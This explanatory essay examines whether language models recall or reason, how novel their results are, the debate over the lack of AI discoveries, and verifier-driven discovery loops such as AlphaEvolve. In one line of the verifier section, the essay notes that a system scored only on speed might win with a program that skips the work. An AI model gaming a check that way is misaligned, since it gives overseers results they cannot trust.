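# Knowledge, Reasoning and Novelty in Forecasts of AI Discovery and Risk

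## What knowledge, reasoning and novelty mean here

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, made such programs familiar, and people have argued ever since about what happens when one of them answers a question well. Some think it mostly retrieves and rearranges what people have already written, while others think it can reason to results nobody has written down. Many forecasts depend on which view the forecaster holds. People who hold the first view tend to expect little new science from AI, slow progress towards machines that do research, and no dangers beyond those already described in print. The disagreement is largely about what "knowledge", "reasoning" and "novel" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

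### How a model learns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages, starting with pre-training. Developers gather text and other data from across the internet, and the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. With text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). When the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another. Some much-copied passages end up in the weights nearly word for word because reproducing them is the best way to predict them, even though no step in the procedure stores documents for later lookup. The weights also capture looser regularities, such as grammar or the usual steps of a proof.

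*Recorded knowledge* means the facts, methods and arguments that somebody has already written down where a model could have trained on them or could look them up. Much of the later discussion depends on including methods as well as facts.

Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model produces an answer and receives a reward or a penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward is sometimes based on human raters' preferences, but for mathematics and code it can come from a check of correctness. Such a check is a *verifier*, a test outside the model that determines whether a proposed result is correct, or better than the last one. Proof checkers, measurements of a program's running time and laboratory assays are all verifiers. Training against a verifier rewards any answer that passes, even if no one has written down how to reach it.

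### What a right answer leaves open

*Recall* means producing an answer because it, or a close copy of it, was in the training data. *Reasoning* means deriving an answer that was not stored, by combining steps that the model has learned or the user has supplied. The two can look identical. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may reply "Austin" because that exact question was in its training data, or because it combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

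Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers examined this case by looking at the internal activity of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found activity representing "Dallas is in Texas", and then a link from Texas to Austin. When they swapped the Texas activity for California's, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model was using the intermediate step, so it was reasoning by the definition above, though only minimally. The method doesn't scale yet, because it captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

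For nearly every other answer, people have to infer the process from the output, and a two-way split between memorization and reasoning is too simple. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adds a third category between them, comprehension, in which a model uses learned associations that still work when a question is reworded but does no step-by-step search. In the paper's example from school mathematics, a model that has seen three problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth. After ten thousand, it can solve the next one by comprehension, even though the exact numbers are new.

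They also point out that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a single pass can't solve a problem that needs an open-ended number of steps. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. They cite a proof that, under idealised assumptions, a model allowed t(n) written steps on an input of length n can carry out any computation that takes t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. So in any test of reasoning, it matters whether the model is allowed to write out intermediate steps before answering.

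Chess separates recall from reasoning more cleanly than school sums do. Thousands of books record that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side. In a standard opening, a model may make a sound knight move purely from recall, because databases contain many games with that position. If the pieces are arranged in a way that no game has ever reached, the model has no recorded move to recall. If it still makes legal moves on board after board, it must be applying the recorded rule to new positions.

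*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) reports roughly this test on 1,500 of the approximately 10^43 legal chess positions. A third had occurred at least 1,000 times in masters' games, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces placed at random. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed illegal moves in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0% of them respectively, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6%. The rules are the same in every position, so a program that had fully mastered them shouldn't make illegal moves so much more often in some groups than in others.

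The 72% needs some care because the "illegal" count includes answers in garbled notation. These made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers and nearly half of its failures, though the overall pattern holds when the researchers score a second notation. Both models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings. When the researchers let OpenAI's GPT-5 reason more, the average loss from its moves fell by 72%, though it still did much worse on the scattered boards than on the others. I would not read this as proof of either camp's view. Gemini made legal moves on almost half of the scattered boards, which can't be recall but doesn't amount to a dependable grasp of the rules.

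A high score on unseen positions is ambiguous too. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a tiny model only on chess positions paired with their best moves. On checkmate puzzles absent from its training data, it found the right move in 81.7% of positions. ChessGPT-Base, which is more than a hundred times larger and was also trained on writing about chess, did so in 27.9%. Tang attributes the result to pattern-matching. The tiny model hadn't stored the answers, but few people would say it understood chess. Its ability falls in the unclear middle ground that Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension.

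In the same study, RedPajama, a small general-purpose model, named a legal move 19.3% of the time on a single try. With ten tries, at least one was legal in 50.8% of positions. When Tang added a verifier, an outside checker that rejected bad moves and gave the reason, the figure rose to 95.3%. The verifier helped less with finding the best move, which the model managed in 21.2% of positions, up from 1.2%. So a claim about what a model can do is incomplete unless it specifies what outside help, such as a verifier, the model has.

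Another way to separate recall from reasoning is to alter the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that an edit that changes the meaning should change a derived answer but not a recalled one, while a paraphrase should do the reverse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which removes the trick.

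Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, whereas 100 human participants scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The more of a riddle a model could reproduce from its opening words, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version, which is hard to explain without recall. But these models, too, ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped looking for a trick on most of the altered riddles. Recall interfered with reasoning here, which is a weaker finding than an absence of reasoning.

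When a model reasons, it can take a method from its training documents and work out the answer itself. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which training documents most influenced the outputs of two models. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems they usually didn't, but they tended to show how to get such an answer, with a formula or a piece of code.

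### Three grades of novelty

*Recombination* means joining recorded facts or methods in a way nobody has recorded before. Recombinations range from trivial ones to ones that have changed a science, so it helps to grade them. *Computer Models of Creativity*, by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), offers the standard typology. It separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and only the second kind counts as novel in what follows. It then describes three ways of reaching a new idea, which correspond fairly well to three grades of novelty.

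The lowest grade is a *new result by known methods*, an unrecorded answer reached with recorded techniques. It corresponds to what Boden calls exploratory creativity, which means exploring an established space of ideas under its existing rules. Computers did this long before language models. Boden describes BACON, a family of programs under development since the 1970s, which rediscovered Boyle's law and Ohm's law from old experimental data and also produced a more general version of Black's law, which concerns heat.

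A *new combination*, the middle grade, joins recorded ideas from separate areas for the first time. Boden calls this combinational creativity, and one of her examples is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump.

The highest grade is a *new concept*, an idea that cannot be stated in the field's existing terms. It corresponds loosely to transformational creativity, in which someone changes or drops a rule that defines the space. Boden's example is August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, made when chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms. Kekulé broke a rule, but he did not need new vocabulary, because chemists already had the word "ring". Einstein's account of gravity as curved spacetime fits the definition of a new concept better.

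*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) distinguishes Boden's three types of creativity by what each one changes. Combining changes where the parts of a solution come from, exploring changes the solution but keeps the rules, and transforming changes the rules.

The grades measure distance from the record, not difficulty. Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three for computers. She argued that any program can pair up stored ideas endlessly, but picking out the pairs worth having takes vast knowledge of the world, which no program had in 2009. Language models now come much closer to having it. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) tests how well models connect random pairs, such as a blue whale and a mattress. Its current version covers 35 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The models do 10 to 16 percentage points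 better at finding associations and analogies than at blending the two things into one.

Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, since even a small rule change allows something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was deep. Boden also grants the objection that BACON's programmers told it to look for mathematical relationships, when the real breakthrough, centuries earlier, was to ask whether nature had any. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary that predates the results of 2026, adds that correct new findings are fairly easy to produce, for instance by chaining a few well-known facts, but interesting ones are hard to produce. Researchers judge what is interesting partly by taste and fashion.

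### The inference in four premises

Behind many forecasts, and behind the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question why models that hold so much of the record had discovered so little, stands an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Models succeed mostly through recorded knowledge.
2. What rests on recorded knowledge cannot go beyond it.
3. So models will not make new science.
4. So automated research and novel hazards are remote.

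Each step can fail separately. The first two seem sound together largely because "rests on recorded knowledge" has two meanings. If it means that models recall their answers, premise 2 is almost trivially true, but premise 1 is false of the Dallas question and of every legal move on a scattered chessboard. If it means that models use recorded methods, premise 1 is hard to deny, but premise 2 is false even for the lowest grade of novelty, because long division is a recorded method and most of the sums one could do with it have never been written down.

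In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) makes a different argument against premise 2. He argues that models that learn from human judgement rarely surpass human expertise, while models that train against the real world can extend it. If he is right, the premise described earlier models fairly but is becoming outdated.

Premise 3 may be false for new results but still true for new concepts. It could also be true for reasons unrelated to premises 1 and 2, for instance if the science in question needs experiments that nobody has run.

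Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 3. *Research automation* means AI systems doing research work that people did before, with less human direction or none. Most research work isn't transformational, and Boden remarks that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. Conversely, a model might make discoveries while limits on laboratories and computing power still hold automated research back.

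In discussions of hazards, *uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine and a textbook. A model that only recalls can still provide uplift if it finds and explains information the person could not have found or understood alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released recent models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This concern applies even if neither the model nor the novice discovers anything new. Uplift is limited by *tacit knowledge*, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely manage to write down, such as recognizing when a cell culture is about to go bad.

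The forecasts therefore need quite different things from a model, and only the founding of a new theory always calls for a new concept.

| Forecast | Grade of novelty it needs | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Solving an open problem | New result by known methods for some problems, a higher grade for others | A verifier, such as a proof checker |
| Speeding up AI research | New result by known methods | Verifiers such as running time; computing power for experiments |
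| Founding a new theory | New concept | The field's judgement, often over years |
| Helping a novice with a known threat | None; recall can be enough | Uplift over other sources; tacit knowledge |
| Designing a novel threat | Usually a new combination; sometimes a new result by known methods | Real-world testing; tacit knowledge |

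## What the lack of AI discoveries was taken to show

Many people reached the third step of that inference, that models will not make new science, more directly. They noted that models had absorbed most of the written record and that millions of people were using them, yet nobody could name a discovery the models had made.

### Patel, Wyeth and Wolf

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why AI systems that had memorized more or less all of human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two separate things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure in that connection.

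The question implies that if a system knows far more than any scientist and still finds nothing, it must lack something major. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought models drew the connections an ordinary person would draw and weren't yet skilled enough to do more, though he called them "just on the cusp" of it, particularly in biology, where a researcher has to know a great deal. He said he didn't really have an answer for why so much extra knowledge hadn't already made up for modest skill.

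The economist Alex Tabarrok joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He was less sure when he returned to the subject in February 2025 in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*, where he repeated Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

The same month, Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, wrote on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI forecasts, that AI models had never done anything important. He said they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", and called this a crux, meaning that his wider view depended on it. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, responded by asking readers for counterexamples.

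Demski's own candidate was a second-hand account of a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. After searching the internet without success, the chemist asked a language model, which gave a plausible explanation of what was causing the fault and suggested a change to the set-up. The change worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had got it from the internet, but he kept searching and never found it.

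Readers suggested other possible AI discoveries, and sceptics objected to each. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, had shown that a "cap set" (a set of points with no three in a line) of 512 points exists in eight dimensions, but the language model's role was to write millions of programs within a larger search. Google's AI co-scientist had proposed a hypothesis that a laboratory had already confirmed but not yet published. But the hypothesis was one of five, and one reader reported that the team had given the system a related finding of its own. In a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, a model had suggested a conjecture and then found a neater proof of it than the humans had. But the humans had proved it first, and they had picked the model's proof out from many bad ones.

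One participant thought this last objection would also apply to mathematicians, who think up half-baked generalizations and throw most of them away. In the participant's view, when a model thinks up the ideas and a person throws out the bad ones, the insight belongs to both. If the person got all the credit until a model could do the whole job, the model's progress would then look like a sudden jump.

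Part of the trouble was that Wyeth had set two standards. He accepted that models could solve unseen problems by standard methods, and said he wanted to see conceptual knowledge. Yet he also said a proof of any open conjecture in mathematics would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. Some open conjectures can be proved by a known method that nobody had tried on them. Such a proof meets the second standard, but it is a new result by known methods, which is roughly what he had already granted. Wyeth later explained that he had never meant trivia, such as the value of an expression nobody had bothered to calculate, and he admitted that the line is blurred.

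Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, set a higher standard for AI in *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025). He had been a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but found as a doctoral student that he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thought models were similar because they do "manifold filling", his term for filling in the gaps between things people already know. The hardest benchmarks of the day tested only that, he argued, because every question had a known answer. In his view, science advances when somebody asks whether the textbooks are wrong, as Copernicus did about the earth and the sun. In June, Fortune (2025) reported his view that inventing Go is a bigger challenge than mastering it.

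Wolf's examples differ in their grade of novelty. Special relativity, which starts from the assumption that light has the same speed in every frame of reference, is a fair candidate for a new concept. CRISPR is a weaker one. Biologists already knew it as part of a bacterial immune system when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Their proposal applied a known mechanism to a known goal, so it was a new combination, though an extremely valuable one. There is no obvious reason why a system that fills gaps between existing facts could never arrive at something like it.

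### Why a capable model might find nothing

Patel's favourite example of a discovery by connection partly undercuts his argument. Somebody noticed that magnesium deficiency has effects on the brain that resemble a migraine, and suggested treating migraines with magnesium supplements. Everyone who had read about both subjects before then had missed the connection, and so had failed the test that Patel was setting for models.

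The blogger Scott Alexander made this reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. He pointed out that English speakers use "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" all their lives, but almost none notice unprompted that the words share an old root to do with luck, even though the link is obvious once a dictionary points it out. Patel answered that some people do find such links, and gave the example of the archaeologist David Anthony. Anthony saw that languages across India and Europe share words for "wheel" and "cart" and inferred that a single people must once have linked them, and genetic evidence supported him about a decade later. Alexander responded that Anthony had thought about the problem for years and had good instincts about where to look, which is different from having all the facts in memory.

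Arithmetic supports Alexander. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and checking them at one second each would take about 16,000 years. So knowing everything helps much less than Patel's question implies, unless something narrows the search. This explains why discoveries made by connecting facts are rare, but it is no reason to expect models to be better at them than people.

Tabarrok's joke suggests a different reply, that nobody had really tried. Alexander imagined a program that would make a model compare every pair of words, note the similar ones on a scratch pad and think harder wherever many notes accumulated, and he doubted that anyone had built it. On the same podcast, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo added that ordinary training gives a model little incentive to make such connections, so its failure to make them is weak evidence of what training could achieve. Patel thought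 Google DeepMind had tried. He also said that if training for discovery is so hard to set up, perhaps forecasters should expect progress to take longer.

Models may also need encouragement to make discoveries. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that laboratories should train a model to believe it can solve unsolved problems, so that people don't have to keep encouraging it. People were doing so in 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from Anthropic's search for weaknesses in cryptography: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

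In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern accepted that the lack of AI discoveries was real and looked for a cause in how models run. Their weights are frozen after training, so they learn nothing lasting from their own work. Gwern could not think of anyone with equivalent amnesia who had ever produced a major novelty. People also keep thinking when they have no task, and sometimes have an idea about something they haven't considered for years, whereas a model computes only when someone prompts it.

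Gwern's remedy is a program that runs in the background:

1. It draws two stored items at random.
2. It prompts a model to find a link between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, acting as critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Ideas that score well go back into the store, where later draws can pair them with something else.

The last step lets the program build up combinations of several facts while searching only pairs. Gwern expects the program to work because recognizing a good idea is easier than having one, much as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to invent it.

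Almost every pair would be useless, so the search would be expensive. Gwern's rough upper bound is twenty times the ordinary cost. Few customers would pay this "daydreaming tax", but a laboratory might, to produce training data that its competitors couldn't copy. The critic looks like the weak part because it is another language model, not an outside verifier. Ideas that merely sound good would get through, and the system would use them to generate more. Gwern also raises this danger, and wonders whether outside judges should review the results before the system keeps them.

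Other people in the LessWrong debate thought Wyeth was wrong to focus on whether models had produced any insights at all. Even a generator of random words will eventually print one, so a single insight proves little. They wanted to know whether a model could produce and recognize insights about as often as a human scientist does, without a person doing most of the work beforehand, and in early 2025 they thought the answer was no. This claim is more useful than Wyeth's for forecasting research automation, but it is also weaker, because a single counterexample would not refute it.

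Patel noticed that his question raised a problem for sceptics. If models lack only general reasoning, a model that acquired it could apply it to all recorded knowledge, and the effects could be enormous. Kokotajlo replied that his own forecast, which people already thought extreme, hadn't taken this into account.

### How much the silence was worth

A small calculation shows how far the absence should have moved anyone. All the probabilities in it are invented. Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster gives even odds to two hypotheses, that models can make discoveries and that they cannot. If they cannot, the chance of having seen no accepted discovery is 0.9. (It is a little below 1 because people sometimes accept a false claim.) If they can, the chance of having seen none is 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

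P(cannot, given none seen) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

So belief in "cannot" rises from 50% to 75%. Then a discovery turns up and survives checking. Say that this has a probability of 0.05 if models cannot discover and 0.7 if they can:

P(cannot, given one verified) = (0.75 × 0.05) / (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18

The silence had multiplied the odds on "cannot" by three, and a single verified case divides them by fourteen.

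The 0.3 is really a guess about how hard people had tried. Suppose that a model capable of discovery succeeds once in every thousand serious attempts, another invented figure. The chance that n attempts in a row all fail is then 0.999 to the power n, and the same forecaster ends up in very different places:

| Serious attempts so far | Chance of no discovery if models can discover | Belief in "cannot" after seeing none |
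|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 1,200 | 0.30 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 99% |

A lack of discoveries is no evidence after a hundred attempts and nearly conclusive evidence after five thousand. Nobody in 2025 knew how many attempts counted. Gwern pointed out that tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since late 2022, but most of them presumably weren't working on unsolved problems. An attempt also counts only if somebody notices that it succeeded. Demski's chemist assumed the model's idea came from the internet, and a less stubborn person would not have looked into it further.

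The calculation also makes no distinction between earlier and later models. The lack of discoveries by 2023 models is good evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about their successors. Kokotajlo complained on the podcast that people keep finding a limitation in current models and declaring the whole approach doomed, only for new models to overcome it a year or two later.

Even a forecaster who was 99% sure that models weren't discovering things wouldn't know why. The lack of discoveries fits the view that models merely recall, but it fits equally well with Gwern's explanation that their weights are frozen and Kokotajlo's that they lack the relevant training. Engineers might fix either of the last two problems.

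### Where the argument stood by late 2026

The claim of "precisely zero" discoveries is now false. In May 2026, OpenAI's *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* announced a result that meets Wyeth's test if a disproof counts as well as a proof. A later OpenAI model solved ten problems on which, according to the company, the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. By August the debate had shifted to the rate of discovery, as in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

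Wyeth changed his mind earlier in the year, though for other reasons. He had lost a bet with Kokotajlo about the length of tasks that models could complete. He had expected to lose, but Claude Opus 4.6's score still surprised him. He wrote that the predictions in his post on how language models work "were probably wrong", and that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not.

The argument about reliability is stronger. OpenAI reported that each of the ten solutions cost under $2,000, but Willison noticed that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If nine attempts failed for every one that worked, a solution would still cost less than $20,000, which is cheap for a problem that had been stuck for a decade. If 999 failed, it could cost up to $2 million. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) raises a similar doubt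 about a particle-physics formula that GPT-5.2 conjectured and another OpenAI model proved. It accepts the result as new but asks how far the method generalizes.

OpenAI also chose the ten problems. Gwern's explanation therefore looks wrong for questions people have already posed, since a model can evidently answer some of them without daydreaming. The explanation could still be right about connections that nobody would think to ask for, such as Patel's hypothetical cure. A cure would also be harder to verify than a proof, because a computer can check a proof, while a drug has to go through trials.

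The importance of the discoveries is harder to judge, partly because opinions shift after the announcement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a trick for one of his proofs. He later added that the trick should have been obvious, and that a human had since found a better one, which also resolved a problem the paper had left open. Wyeth wondered whether GPT-5 had slowed the research down overall, though he guessed that it had helped. People also downgrade human results in hindsight, so such episodes are weak evidence about models in particular.

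The claim about new concepts has held up best. One of Wyeth's readers on LessWrong had predicted that models might become useful for proving or disproving conjectures but not for inventing mathematical ideas, and the results of 2026 don't contradict that. Wolf's essay had predicted that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than anything by the best mathematicians, but said that this wouldn't count as the kind of breakthrough he meant.

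But the absence of such breakthroughs was never strong evidence that models couldn't make them. Wolf estimated that the whole world produces one or two paradigm shifts a year. Suppose the figure is two, and that capable models would contribute a hundredth of what all human scientists do. Both numbers are guesses, but on them, capable models would have produced an average of about 0.05 paradigm shifts in the 28 months between ChatGPT's release and Wolf's essay. The chance of seeing none would have been about 95%, so a forecaster who started at even odds should have moved to only about 51% that models lacked the ability. Wolf suggested a better test, which was to take a discovery too recent to be in a model's training data and see whether the model starts asking the right questions. He admitted that this would be difficult, because most models train on nearly everything people have written.

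## How combining known facts can yield new results

In 1986, Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, produced a counterexample to the second premise of the inference, that nothing based on recorded knowledge can go beyond it. Without running any experiments, he noticed that some medical articles described what goes wrong in a disease, that others described something that corrects the same problems, and that nobody seemed to have connected the two.

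### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, the blood vessels of the fingers tighten in the cold until blood stops flowing. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a software tool for biomedical discovery, gives the order in which Swanson worked:

1. He searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red blood cells.
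2. This suggested a wider subject to search, the factors that affect blood. He looked there for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of these showed that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. He joined the two findings into a hypothesis, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that he compared the titles by hand. It also mentions another shared term, the clumping of platelets, which are the cell fragments that start a clot.

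Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, explain that if one literature shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, someone who read both could infer that A may affect C. They look for literatures that are "noninteractive", meaning that neither cites the other and that other articles seldom or never cite them together. This helps to check that the inference is new, but someone may have had the idea without publishing it, so Swanson and Smalheiser claim only that it was missing from the public record. They also don't treat the inference as proof, since fish oil, for example, might thin the blood too little to help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

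Doctors at Albany Medical College ran the test as a double-blind trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). The 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The doctors then cooled the patients' fingers and timed how long the blood took to stop flowing. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, benefited. Among primary patients whose fingers had reacted at the start, five of 11 on fish oil did not react at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

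Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, claimed the trial as support for his method. He relied on an early report from April 1988, and the conclusion he quoted did not yet limit the benefit to primary Raynaud's. The trial also had very small groups, of 11 and nine patients, so it is modest evidence for fish oil, but it does show that the hypothesis was worth testing. It is unclear whether the doctors got the idea from Swanson. They said they ran the trial because of fish oil's effect on blood vessels, so the link may have been less hidden than the citations suggested.

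Besides his success with fish oil, Swanson found the link between magnesium and migraine, Patel's favourite example, in 1988 through eleven indirect connections. One of them is that magnesium can inhibit "spreading depression", a wave of reduced activity that crosses the surface of the brain and may play a part in migraine. By 1996, more than 12 research groups had reported that migraine patients had low magnesium or improved when they took it. Swanson and Smalheiser list seven cases in ten years, including a warning that indomethacin, a drug that seemed to protect people against Alzheimer's disease, might also make patients' thinking worse.

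These are all new combinations, the middle grade of novelty, and each consists of parts that were already published. They show that Premise 2 is false for that grade too, without relying on any facts about language models.

### More combinations than anyone can check

Seven hypotheses in ten years is few for a database that held eight million records. There were plenty of possible links, but a person had to decide which ones meant anything. Swanson and Smalheiser's program, Arrowsmith, takes the titles of articles on two subjects, lists every word the two sets share, drops about 5,000 uninformative words and shows the user the titles that the remaining words connect. Swanson and Smalheiser found that judging these connections takes a high level of expertise in the subject, and that the meaning of ordinary language in titles and abstracts was a serious obstacle to automating it.

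Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, processed 12.9 million medical records and noted which of 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other objects appeared in the same title or abstract. He found 10.9 million associated pairs, only 0.17% of the roughly 6.4 billion possible pairs.

Most of the others are connected indirectly, because even an obscure object usually has at least one very common partner, such as "blood", which appears in 17.5% of the records. Through that partner, the object is two steps from almost everything else. Wren concludes that inferable links are extremely abundant and that the hard part is judging which are informative.

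*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* examines Swanson's own case with a search that started from Raynaud's and used only records from before 1986. The search found 1,852 linking terms. Under one ranking rule, 8% of them were useful and fish oil ranked 141st among the candidates. Removing unpromising terms with a trained classifier and filtering by type of term raised fish oil to 80th. Under a different ranking rule, the same filtering raised it from 128th to 45th, which still left 44 other candidates to consider first.

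*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), an economics paper, models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties. Each successful new idea joins the stock and can itself be combined with others.

The numbers grow very quickly. A stock of 1,000 ideas makes

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

and

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples.

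Suppose that one pair of ideas in 100 yields a usable new idea (the rate is invented for illustration). Testing every pair in a stock of 1,000 ideas would add 4,995 more. The resulting 5,995 ideas would form almost 18 million pairs. If one in 100 of the new pairs also worked, the third round would start with more than 16 billion pairs.

Now suppose the world can test only 10,000 pairs in each round. Every round then adds 100 ideas, whether half a million pairs are available or 16 billion. Progress speeds up only if people test faster or choose better pairs to test. *Recombinant Growth* argues that the ultimate limit on growth is "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas" into usable form.

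Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, notes that combinations had largely disappeared from the leading models of growth. He brings them back by treating ideas as draws from a probability distribution and letting the number of draws grow combinatorially. The number has to grow this fast because the best draw improves slowly as more are added. If the quality of combinations follows an exponential distribution, the best of N draws is expected to be about ln N + 0.58 times as good as the average one. That is 13.7 times for all the pairs of 1,000 ideas and 19.5 times for all the triples. There are 333 times as many triples as pairs, but the best triple is only about 42% better than the best pair, and finding it requires searching through 166 million triples.

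A language model could help with both choosing links and checking them. Arrowsmith could only match words, but a language model can judge a link by what the words mean, so it may choose better. For some problems, a computer can also do the checking.

### A loop that keeps what works

AlphaEvolve, a Google system from 2025, and TTT-Discover, from 2026, both rely on automatic checking. They follow versions of one loop:

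1. **Propose.** A language model suggests a solution, often a change to an existing program.
2. **Test.** A verifier runs the result and scores it.
3. **Keep.** The system stores the solutions that score well and drops the others.
4. **Vary.** The model works from the stored solutions to make new proposals, and the loop starts again.

Keeping improvements and varying them matter as much as testing. Suppose one in 100 of a model's proposed changes makes a program 1% faster. If the system went back to the original program every time, 10,000 proposals would leave it with a program only 1% faster. If it keeps each improvement and builds on it, it accumulates about 100 of them, and the running time falls to 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%. The loop can produce a program that nobody has written before, even if the model never suggests a change that gives more than a 1% improvement.

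The verifier also has to measure the right thing. If it measured only speed, the winner might be a program that skipped the work.

AlphaEvolve's language models make direct changes to the code of an algorithm. TTT-Discover, described in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, goes further by continuing to train its model at "test time", when the model is in use after its ordinary training has ended. What the model learns about a problem therefore changes its weights. Gwern's complaint that models cannot learn from their own work does not apply to such a system, at least while it is working on that problem.

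Cunningham quotes the main results from the two papers' abstracts. AlphaEvolve found a more efficient way to schedule work in Google's data centres and a simpler but equivalent circuit for a specialised chip. It also sped up the training of the language model it runs on. In mathematics and computer science, it produced provably correct algorithms that beat the previous best on a range of problems.

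TTT-Discover set records on Erdős' minimum overlap problem in number theory and on an inequality in mathematical analysis. It wrote programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as earlier ones. It also beat previous results on past problems from AtCoder, a programming competition, and on removing noise from measurements of single cells. Experts or the competitions' organizers reviewed the solutions.

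If a model's solution beats every known one, that is good evidence that the model didn't recall it, although a better solution sometimes already exists where experts haven't looked. Most of these solutions are probably new results from known methods, and a few may be new combinations.

According to its abstract, TTT-Discover also reports results for every problem the researchers attempted, with a new best in almost all of them. OpenAI's ten solved problems came without the total number attempted, as Willison pointed out. TTT-Discover's results are still limited evidence about science in general, because the researchers picked problems that come with a score.

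It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the language model. Cunningham compares two results from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 on making a program for a graphics chip run faster. The best speed-up was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it) and 427-fold with an experimental one.

Earlier AI discovery systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each handled one kind of problem, but Cunningham thinks people can adapt the newer methods fairly quickly to any optimization problem. However, much of science is not posed as an optimization problem, so someone has to decide how to score possible answers before the loop can start.

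### Sharing knowledge and creating it

Cunningham contrasts "knowledge-sharing" models, which learn from human judgement, with "knowledge-creating" models, which train against the real world, in practice against a verifier. If a knowledge-sharing model happened on something its raters didn't know, they had no reliable way to reward it.

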